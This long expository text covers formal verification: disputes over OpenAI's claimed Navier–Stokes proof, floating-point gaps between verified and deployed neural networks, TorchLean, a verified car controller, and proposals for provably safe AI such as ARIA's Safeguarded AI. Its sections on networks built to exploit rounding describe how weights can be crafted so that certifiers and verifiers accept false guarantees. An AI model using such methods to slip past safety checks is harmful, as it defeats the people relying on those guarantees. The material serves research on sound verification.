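According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 cooperating AI agents found a proof of options C and D in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that for every viscosity there is a smooth force that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound as time approaches 1, while the energy stays bounded. Option C follows because smooth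 solutions of bounded energy are unique. Any such solution that lasted for all time would have to match the constructed flow before time 1, so its speed would also grow without bound as time approaches 1.

Most specialists had been asking whether the Navier-Stokes equations break down without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) describes the force as a loophole in the official wording of the Clay problem. He quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that the Clay problem is settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved".

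The logic of the four options supports Silvestre. A concerns flows without a force, while C allows one, so both could be true and a proof of C leaves A open. The force in OpenAI's paper is also chosen to fit the flow. For any incompressible flow, one can calculate the force that would make it satisfy the equations. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while this force remains smooth.

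The case for the result starts with Fefferman's text, which explicitly permits a smooth force. He offered the four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was thrilled by the solution. Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach through external forces with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, points out in Howlett's article that all known fluids are subject to some force. OpenAI adds that the fluid's motion causes the breakdown, not an infinite force put in by hand. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who works at OpenAI, complained in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* that the controversy was burying the main news, that AI had solved a Millennium problem.

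Howlett also writes that the language model found the loophole. But by OpenAI's account, its staff gave options A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the successful group had not replaced its question with an easier one. The choice of question came from the official text and the people who wrote the prompts.

A theorem published nine days after the announcement strengthened the critics' case. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) considered forces that are analytic in space, meaning that a power series gives their values near every point. A force of zero is analytic. With such a force, the velocity would be analytic in space too, and the values of an analytic function on a small ball determine it on the whole connected region. OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric about an axis in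 a shrinking core, so with an analytic force it would have to be symmetric throughout the region around the singular point. The three mathematicians proved that symmetric flows obeying the growth bounds of OpenAI's construction stay smooth.

So nobody can simply remove the force from this construction. The theorem covers only constructions with both the symmetric core and the particular growth bounds, which makes it narrower than Howlett's report that OpenAI's method can never answer the question without a force. It does not rule out a breakdown without a force by some other route. Constantin and colleagues also do not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof.

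OpenAI has the better case on the wording of the prize problem, and Silvestre does not dispute that. But the critics are right that mathematicians still don't know whether a fluid can break down by itself. Lean has no bearing on this disagreement, which is about what question Fefferman should have asked in 2000. According to Xataka's *OpenAI asegura que su IA ha resuelto más de 100 problemas matemáticos*, the Clay Institute has said that the problem is apparently settled but that evaluation takes time.

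An erratum had already corrected Fefferman's text by adding that in the periodic case the pressure must be periodic too. Without this condition, a fluid at rest with no force on it could start moving as a whole at any smoothly varying velocity a(t) with a(0) = 0, driven by the pressure p = −a′(t)·x. This motion satisfies both equations, so a single initial state would have infinitely many solutions. So a hypothesis can be missing from an expert's prose as well as from a formal statement.

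OpenAI later said that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium problem, and its advisers released Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence, and quotes a passage from the official problem description that excludes such a result unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. If the post describes the code correctly, the result does not meet the problem's requirements, even if every kernel accepts the proof.

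### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper and as Lean code, and the two do not match. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge describes the discrepancies in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). One concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the derivatives of one function in terms of the derivatives of another. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), the paper's estimate needs four additional derivatives and the Lean result uses five. The Lean version assumes more, so it does not imply the lemma in the paper. Hansen's team found that the Lean code often requires stronger bounds than the paper does. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that it took two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch, and that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch.

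These differences do not weaken the final theorem in Lean. The kernel checks each step against the formal lemmas, so a lemma with stronger hypotheses is harmless as long as the later steps satisfy them. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the code also passed checks by verifiers that members of the Lean community had built themselves. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

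The argument in the paper needs evidence of its own. Some comes from Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, who rewrote it in a more readable form. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs the basic flow and introduces a new linear model to explain its core. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) adds the oscillating pulses that keep the force smooth. Their success in reconstructing the argument suggests that it is sound, though their version may have its own mistakes. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work should check the printed proof or use the weaker version that Lean has checked.

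## Matching the formal network to the one that runs

The theorem about the small network concerns exact rational numbers, but deployed networks almost always use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. The device may therefore behave differently from the network in the theorem, even if the theorem is true and expresses the intended property.

### The small network in 32-bit arithmetic

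A floating-point number is a whole number with a limited number of digits, multiplied by a power of two. The common 32-bit format allows 24 binary digits, so its numbers between 1/2 and 1 are the multiples of 2^-24. When the exact result of an operation falls between two floating-point numbers, the processor normally returns the nearer one.

The network is

N(x) = ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(3/2 − x) − (1 − 2^-30)

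The constant 1 − 2^-30 lies between the adjacent 32-bit floats 1 − 2^-24 and 1 and is much closer to 1, so the program stores it as 1. At x = 1 the program computes 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. The exact value is 2^-30, as proved in the theorem, but the device acts only on a positive output, so it does nothing when the program outputs 0.

The program fails on the other inputs too. For every 32-bit number x from 1/2 to 3/2, the subtractions inside the ReLUs and the addition after them happen to be exact, so the program always ends by subtracting 1 from 1 and returns 0. A 64-bit program has 53 binary digits of precision, so it stores the constant exactly and returns 2^-30. If the manufacturer tested the network in 64-bit arithmetic and shipped it in 32-bit arithmetic, the device would never act in use, even though it always acted in testing.

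The order of additions matters too. The number 2^24 + 1 needs 25 binary digits. It lies halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the standard rule for ties gives 2^24. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 2^24, but 2^24 + (1 + 1) = 2^24 + 2.

The same effect can determine whether the small network works. Suppose the designer notices the rounded constant and stores −1 and 2^-30 as separate numbers, which the format can hold exactly. A program that adds −1 first gets (1 − 1) + 2^-30 = 2^-30, while one that adds 2^-30 first gets (1 + 2^-30) − 1 = 0. Both programs compute N in exact arithmetic.

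### A margin larger than the rounding error

The remedy is to prove a bound E on the rounding error and require the exact output N(x) to be at least E. If the program's output N̂(x) satisfies |N̂(x) − N(x)| < E for every 32-bit x in the range, then N̂(x) is positive whenever N(x) ≥ E.

The standard model of rounding provides such an E. Unless the result is too large for the format, a 32-bit addition or subtraction returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u = 2^-24. For the small network, the errors accumulate as follows:

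- The subtractions inside the ReLUs have exact results x − 1/2 and 3/2 − x, which add up to 1, so their errors total at most u. A ReLU does no rounding and never enlarges an error.
- The sum of the two ReLU outputs is at most 1 + u, so rounding it adds at most u(1 + u).
- Storing the constant adds at most u.
- The last subtraction adds at most u times the size of its own result, which is tiny.

The total is slightly more than 3u, so E = 4u = 2^-22 is a safe bound. The theorem's margin, 2^-30, is 256 times too small. If the designer changes the constant to 1 − 2^-22, N(x) equals 2^-22 throughout the range and the program's output is certain to be positive. The bound is cautious because most of these errors are zero, but its proof does not rely on that.

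For larger networks, most of the rounding happens in long sums of products. If a sum has n products, the relative rounding errors together contribute at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, carries such bounds through a network layer by layer, and checks at each one that no number becomes too large for the format.

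Murray's networks are classifiers, which compute a score for each class and choose the highest. An input x is robust if every input within a distance ε of it gets the same class. Let m be the exact margin by which the chosen class beats a competitor, and m̂ the margin that the program computes. Let L be a bound on how fast m can change as the input moves. For any x′ within ε of x,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₂ ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂

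Here E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every point within ε. If the last expression is positive for every competing class, x is robust in the program that runs. The argument needs exact arithmetic because a program has no such L. Rounding can change the program's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The extra terms make little difference to most of the networks Murray tested. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the share of test images certified as robust fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the errors with a 64-bit run raised it to 32.95%. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

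### Networks built to exploit rounding

Someone who controls a network's weights can make its rounding errors as large as they like. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports inputs that violated guarantees from verifiers that ignored rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier that is proved correct and computes in exact fractions. Murray attacked this stronger target by adding a million to every unit in a network's last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer so that the additions cancelled. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger.

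The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but for 24 of these Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the program classified differently. For CIFAR-10 he refuted 370 certificates (7.9%). The same search found no false certificates for the unaltered networks. Their counterexamples appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. Rounding is thus unlikely to invalidate a certificate for such a network by accident, but a recipient who doesn't trust the network's supplier needs the error bound. Murray's new certifier rejected all the false certificates.

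In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently on different machines. They added a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and used its output to switch the network's predictions. The resulting MNIST network had 98.11% accuracy in one format and 0.11% in the other. Other neurons had outputs that depended on the order of additions. One network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received batches of ten.

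They then tested ten configurations of eight well-known verifiers. All ten missed the change of format and the hardest of the three order detectors. That detector never activated in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a sound verifier must cover every order the machine might use. They also proved that interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number, covers the deployed program if it uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding. Without knowing these details of the machine, they expect sound verification to require an impractical amount of computation.

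Murray's bound suggests an easier solution, which is to allow enough error to cover any order of addition. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the absolute values of the terms sum to about 2^25, and the bound allows an error of a little more than 6, enough to cover both 0 and 1. A certifier that uses the bound will be far too cautious about a network like this, though some caution is appropriate. However, Murray's Rocq proof assumes one fixed order, and he relies on a textbook result for the others. Fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as an alternative, avoids the problem because it is essentially whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter unless a sum overflows.

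### TorchLean

TorchLean is designed so that the network in the theorem is the same object as the network that runs. A user writes a PyTorch-style model in Lean, and TorchLean translates it into a computation graph. Each node is an operation, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, defined in Lean's logic. Each tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes.

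The same graph can be evaluated over different kinds of numbers. George and colleagues write ⟦G⟧ for the function that a graph G computes, with a subscript for the kind of number. Over the real numbers, the graph of the small network returns 2^-30 at x = 1, and over 32-bit numbers it returns 0. Over intervals, it returns bounds on the output for a range of inputs. A theorem has to specify which version it is about, so the versions are harder to confuse.

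TorchLean has several versions of 32-bit arithmetic. `IEEE32Exec` defines the format bit by bit in Lean, including infinities and the special value for invalid results, and programs can run it. A second version rounds the exact real result of each operation, which makes error bounds easier to prove. George and colleagues proved that the two agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or is invalid. For speed, users can also use Lean's built-in floating-point numbers or CUDA code for Nvidia's graphics processors, but TorchLean doesn't prove that these match `IEEE32Exec`.

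A Python script imports a network by converting it from ONNX, a common exchange format, into a simpler text file. The script also converts the property to be checked, which is written in the companion format VNN-LIB. A Lean program then reads the file and computes bounds on the graph, or checks bounds that another tool found. TorchLean's results apply only to the graph that Lean receives, so the Python script is part of the trusted base.

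| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| meaning of a graph | defined in Lean |
| backpropagation computes the true derivative | proved over the real numbers, if each operation's derivative rule is correct |
| translation from model code to graph | proved for a restricted class of models |
| interval and linear bounds | proved for some operations |
| certificates from other tools | checked by a Lean program |
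| the two versions of 32-bit arithmetic agree | proved for basic operations without overflow or invalid results |
| the processor matches 32-bit arithmetic in Lean | assumed |

Here "checked" means that a Lean program ran and accepted the data, which is weaker than a proof. In the main import test, this program used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel could not evaluate at the time. The results therefore rest on compiled code and on rounding that no proof covers, although George and colleagues describe them as verified by Lean.

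The experiments are small. On 30 MNIST problems, interval bounds proved none of the properties and linear bounds proved six, while an outside verifier found bounds that would prove 13. In another test, a Lean program certified 318 of 360 digit images for a classifier with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layer, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. Computing with `IEEE32Exec` is much slower. One step in the design of a controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean. George and colleagues acknowledge they are not competing with specialized verifiers on speed.

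### Using a result from a neural-network verifier

Specialized verifiers prove more than TorchLean's own methods do, so authors will often want to use a verifier's results in a Lean proof. They can trust the verifier, check a certificate it produces, or prove the verifier correct.

**Trusting the verifier** takes the least work. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how Vehicle, a tool for specifying networks, generates files for several proof assistants. A user can import a property that an outside verifier has established and use it in a proof about a whole system. The conclusion then depends on the verifier being correct, and such verifiers have had serious faults.

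Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier, unverified certifier. It accepted any output whose scores were all equal, even though the slightest change to the input could then alter the class. It could also miscalculate how sensitive a network was if some of the weights were small. They exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000. The third fault came from floating-point rounding in the certifier's calculations.

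**Checking a certificate** removes the need to trust the search. The small network shows how a single step of bound propagation can serve as a certificate. Interval arithmetic fails here. On the range from 1/2 to 3/2, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so all that intervals show is that N(x) is at least 0 + 0 − (1 − 2^-30), which is negative. They lose the fact that one ReLU grows as the other shrinks. Linear bounds preserve it. For every number z and every slope α from 0 to 1,

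ReLU(z) ≥ αz

This holds for positive z because α is at most 1, and for negative z because αz is then at most zero. A verifier may pick any slopes it likes and send them as the certificate. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two ReLUs, the lower bound on N(x) is

(α₁ − α₂)x − α₁/2 + 3α₂/2 − (1 − 2^-30)

The checker confirms that both slopes lie between 0 and 1 and evaluates this expression at the ends of the range. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, x disappears and the bound is 2^-30. Lean's kernel can check this certificate as easily as the earlier one for this network, but this one doesn't require either ReLU to be active. TorchLean's certificates for α-CROWN, the outside verifier in the MNIST test, contain such slopes.

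When one set of slopes is not enough, a verifier can split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. The result is a tree, and each case at the end of a branch needs its own certificate. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, check trees of this kind from the verifier Marabou. In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1 and the network is

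v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = 2v₂ − v₁

The equation 2v₂ − v₁ − y = 0 must hold, where v₂ is at most 1 and v₁ is at least 0. If y reached 4, the left side would be at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, so y never reaches 4. The certificate lists a multiplier for each of the network's three linear equations, here 0, 0 and 1. By the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear equations and bounds in a case have no common solution.

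Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker, which calculates with exact numbers, in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. They proved that valid multipliers rule out a solution, but they proved only some of the facts needed to show that the checker handles the whole tree correctly, such as that its cases leave nothing out. They report that the extra reliability makes their checker slower than the original C++ one.

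Checking one set of multipliers takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But the tree in a proof that a property holds may have an enormous number of cases, whereas one input that violates the property is enough to prove that it fails. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac et al., 2022) points out that a method for giving every true property a proof of manageable size would settle a major open problem in computer science, and that such a method may not exist.

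Researchers are trying to make certificates smaller and to produce them with more kinds of verifier. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof never uses. Verifiers that replace a large network with a simpler one could not previously produce proofs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part certificate for them in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One part covers the simpler network, and the other shows that the result carries over to the original. They call the work preliminary.

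Large certificates may again require compiled code. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) uses compiled code to check certificates for systems that change continuously over time, rather than for neural networks. It proves once in Lean that the checker accepts only valid claims, accounting for rounding in the checker's own calculations, and then runs the compiled checker on each certificate.

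**Proving the verifier correct** is practical only for a small verifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, consider it generally intractable for full verifiers, which are large programs optimized for speed. Tobler and colleagues managed it for a certifier whose main test is one comparison per competing class. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language that checks programs against specifications. Their proof rules out all three faults they had found, but it applies to a network that computes with exact numbers, so Murray could still produce false certificates for the program that runs. A certificate from Marabou has the same limitation. Whatever the method, the rounding error needs a separate bound.

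### From the weight file to the graphics processor

Several further translations usually separate the formal network from the device, and the first concerns the weights. Every finite floating-point number is an exact fraction, so an author can copy the numbers from the deployed file into the Lean definition without rounding. For the small network, the definition would then contain 1 instead of 1 − 2^-30. The theorem would require 0 to be positive, so the proof would fail and expose the problem before anyone built the device. The certificate should also identify the file, for instance by a cryptographic hash, because retraining or compressing the network produces new weights that the theorem doesn't cover.

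Exporting a network can also change its operations. George and colleagues warn that some exporters run the model once and record its operations, so if the model has two alternative branches, the exported version may contain only the branch taken in that run. The meaning of an ONNX file also depends on the version of the operator set it uses. Some errors leave a file that looks normal. For example, a classifier adds one number to each class score, but if a batch contains as many images as there are classes, software can match the numbers to images instead of classes without causing a shape mismatch.

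A compiler may rearrange additions or merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero. TensorFlow does this in 32-bit arithmetic, so Murray ran his networks with a simpler program whose rounding matched his theory in tests. He extended the theory to cover the replacement by zero, but he did not extend the Rocq proof.

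One can also try to verify the final program directly, with its floating-point operations, instead of following each translation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 problems, with up to three ways of modelling mathematical functions such as the exponential. Most of the tools left most problems undecided. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371 in its basic configuration, but also 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of reporting a false property as true in 10 to 27 cases, depending on the configuration.

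Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order can differ from one run to the next. An error bound that holds for every order covers this, provided the processor uses the precision the bound assumes. That needs checking, because some Nvidia processors have a mode that accepts 32-bit numbers but keeps only 11 significant binary digits of each when multiplying matrices. TorchLean treats graphics-processor code as an outside component and lists what it must guarantee, including the precision, the order of additions and the memory layout. George and colleagues can test these conditions but have not proved them.

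### A verified compression library

A proof may cover only part of a running program, as a case outside machine learning shows. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan tested the library in April and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

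He gave the code to a Claude agent, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not know anyone had verified it. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

One was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculates this size with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2^64. When a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then write past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published his results.

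The other fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorems covered. The reader accepted the size stated in a file's header without checking it against the file's actual size, so a small file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

A Lean theorem doesn't have to rely on Lean's runtime, because nanoda can recheck its proof without it. Gopinathan's conclusion that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime is therefore too broad, but a claim about how a compiled program behaves does depend on the runtime. So does a claim about how a network behaves when it runs. The program that loads the network also reads sizes from a file that may come from an untrusted source, and a memory error there could overwrite the weights that the theorem describes.

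The result is also good evidence for verification, because the agent found no memory-safety faults in the verified code, and compression libraries in C have had many. For a neural network, this suggests extending the proofs to the code that loads the file, or at least fuzzing that code, since it is usually much smaller than the network.

### How large the verified networks are

The largest network whose size Murray states has five hidden layers of 1,024 units and, by a simple count, about 4.2 million weights. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 200,000 times as many. According to Murray, other researchers have applied the same kind of certification to models with billions of parameters, but their results assume exact arithmetic.

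Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. They use operations such as the exponential, whose results are rounded, whereas Murray's theory requires activation functions that don't round. Marabou's proof checker handles only piecewise-linear networks. TorchLean defines attention, the central operation in language models, and can run small models of this type, but its reported bound checks are for much simpler networks.

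The problem is worse at low precision, and many language models run in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. With 16-bit numbers, Murray's certifier couldn't certify a single input for any of his networks. Its error bounds become useless once the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the unit roundoff u, reaches 1. In the 16-bit format he tested, u is 2^-11, so this happens at 2,048 inputs, and layers in large language models are usually wider than that. Hardware that adds 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic has smaller errors, and a bound that accounted for this would be tighter.

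## Carrying a result about a network into a claim about behaviour

Even a proof that accounts for rounding describes only the numbers that a network computes. Whether a self-driving car stays on the road also depends on the sensor that supplies the network's inputs, the steering that carries out its outputs, and the weather. A proof that the car stays on the road has to describe all of these in the formal language too. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) do this for a small example in *Vehicle*, using the specification tool of the same name and the proof assistant Agda.

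### A car in a crosswind

A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a changing wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. A neural network takes the current and previous readings and computes how much to change the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues prove that if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per unit of time, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

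Their model moves in steps of one time unit. If c is the function that the network computes, each step follows these equations:

- new wind = wind + shift
- new position = position + velocity + new wind
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + c(new reading, old reading)

The theorem in Agda is

`finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)`

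where `xs` is a list with a wind shift and a sensor error for each step, and `All ValidObservation xs` is the hypothesis that all of them stay within the limits. The proof uses only one fact about the network. For a current reading x and a previous reading y, both between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let p and q be the car's last two positions, with readings y = p + d and x = q + e, where d and e are the sensor errors. In the last step the car moved by q − p. In the next step it moves by the same amount, plus the network's correction and the new wind shift s, so its next position is

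2q − p + c(x, y) + s = (c(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2e + d + s

The four parts on the right are at most 1.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in size, which add up to 3, half the width of the road. If the last two positions were on the road, the readings were within 3.25, so the bound applied and the next position is on the road too. By induction over the list, every position is on the road, provided the car starts safely, for instance in the middle of the road with no sideways velocity and no wind.

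### Getting the network's bound into Agda

Daggitt and colleagues check the bound on c with the verifier Marabou rather than Agda, because specialized verifiers can handle much larger networks. According to their paper, these verifiers can handle up to millions of neurons, while the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred.

Marabou works with the network's own inputs, which the program scales from the range −4 to 4 down to the range 0 to 1. A violation is then a pair of inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with an output y₀, for which y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. An expert on steering could not easily tell whether this condition is right. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting such conditions to a proof about the whole system. With Vehicle, the user writes the bound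 once, in metres, and the tool generates both the queries for Marabou and the text for Agda.

In the Agda file, the network is a postulate, which is Agda's name for an axiom. The proof of the bound is a call to Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's stored result and compares the network file's current hash with the recorded one. If someone has retrained the network since, the Agda proof fails. Otherwise, Agda accepts the bound without checking it. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace this unchecked step with certificates that the proof assistant can check.

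The claim about a real car therefore depends on all of the following:

| What has to hold | What supports it |
|---|---|
| any controller within the bound keeps the modelled car on the road | a proof that Agda checks |
| the network, computed exactly, is within the bound | Marabou's result, which Agda trusts |
| Vehicle translates the bound correctly for Marabou | a general proof in Agda about the translation |
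| Vehicle translates the bound correctly for Agda | no proof |
| the network file is the one that Marabou examined | Vehicle's comparison of hashes |
| the car runs that network with small enough rounding errors | nothing in the proof |
| the wind and the sensor stay within their limits | measurements, since the theorem assumes it |
| the car moves as the equations describe | road tests, since the model assumes it |

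The last assumption includes several simplifications. The equations give the car's position only once per time unit, so they miss a gust that blows the car off the road and back between two steps. They treat the car as a point, so a car whose centre is 2.9 metres from the middle of the road counts as on the road although nearly half of it is over the edge. They also assume that the car can make any velocity change the network outputs, and the bound permits changes of almost 11 metres per time unit. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario and note that one could use a continuous model instead.

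A failed assumption can permanently end the guarantee. A wind shift of 1.5 could put the car 3.5 metres from the centre, with a reading as high as 3.75. Nobody has proved anything about the network's output for such a reading, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the car to return.

A monitor in the car can detect some of these failures. If z is the reading that follows x and y, the equations imply that z − 2x + y − c(x, y) has absolute value at most 2 as long as the wind and the sensor error stay within their limits. The monitor can compute this quantity at every step and switch the car to a backup, such as braking, if its absolute value exceeds 2. A value that large proves that an assumption has failed, but the monitor can miss some failures because a strong gust and a sensor error can partly cancel.

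### World models and safety specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same structure for AI systems in general. A **world model** would describe mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a **safety specification** would define which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** would provide evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the car example, the equations and the limits on wind and sensor form the world model, `OnRoad` is the specification, and Marabou and Agda together are the verifier.

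Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from black-box simulators to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a formal account of everything people want. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and only the top three count as strong.

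The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. Where nobody can assign probabilities, as with much of human behaviour, the model can include a set of possibilities, and the verifier must cover every one. The car theorem treats the wind this way, since it holds for any sequence of shifts within the limit.

A dependent-type-theory kernel could check the final claim. Let `W` be the set of world models that the designers consider possible, and let `risk w A` be the probability that the system A violates the specification in the model w. The claim might then be

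`∀ w ∈ W, risk w A ≤ 1/1000000`

The kernel would confirm that a proposed proof has this type, but not that the real world resembles any member of `W` or that `risk` measures the harm people care about. If the evidence comes from sampling, the kernel can check a theorem about the sampling method but not whether someone collected the samples properly.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee with each step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system proved to meet its specification for n steps in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. After 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The kernel can check this arithmetic, but ε has to be estimated from observation.

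### Hardware that demands a proof

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made the more radical proposal that powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Secure devices called provable contracts would apply similar rules to physical actions, so that a drone or a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. They considered neural networks too messy to verify, so they expected most of the deployed programs to be ordinary code. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them in this form, with proofs.

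In this scheme, the device would store a definition of `Complies`, receive a program `p` with a proposed proof, and run `p` only if the kernel accepted the proof as a term of type `Complies p`.

Tegmark and Omohundro say that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". That holds if the theory is sound, but the device would check proofs with a particular program, which could have bugs. A device that relied on the two kernels that accepted the Collatz "disproof" could also have accepted a harmful program with a false proof of compliance. The proposal therefore needs a verified kernel, or at least several independent, up-to-date kernels.

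### What became of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would build languages and tools, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems.

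Most of that plan has changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. The reasons she gives are that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. The first-round projects continue, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

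Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and cybersecurity is now the first focus for its applications. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and teams to attack them. The tools are still intended for a broad range of systems, including neural controllers, but ARIA's plan no longer includes agreement on a universal gatekeeper.

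### Approximate models

A proof applies to a model, and every model of the physical world leaves something out. The problem is worst in biology, where both proposals were meant to prevent harm from synthetic DNA. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, along with quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

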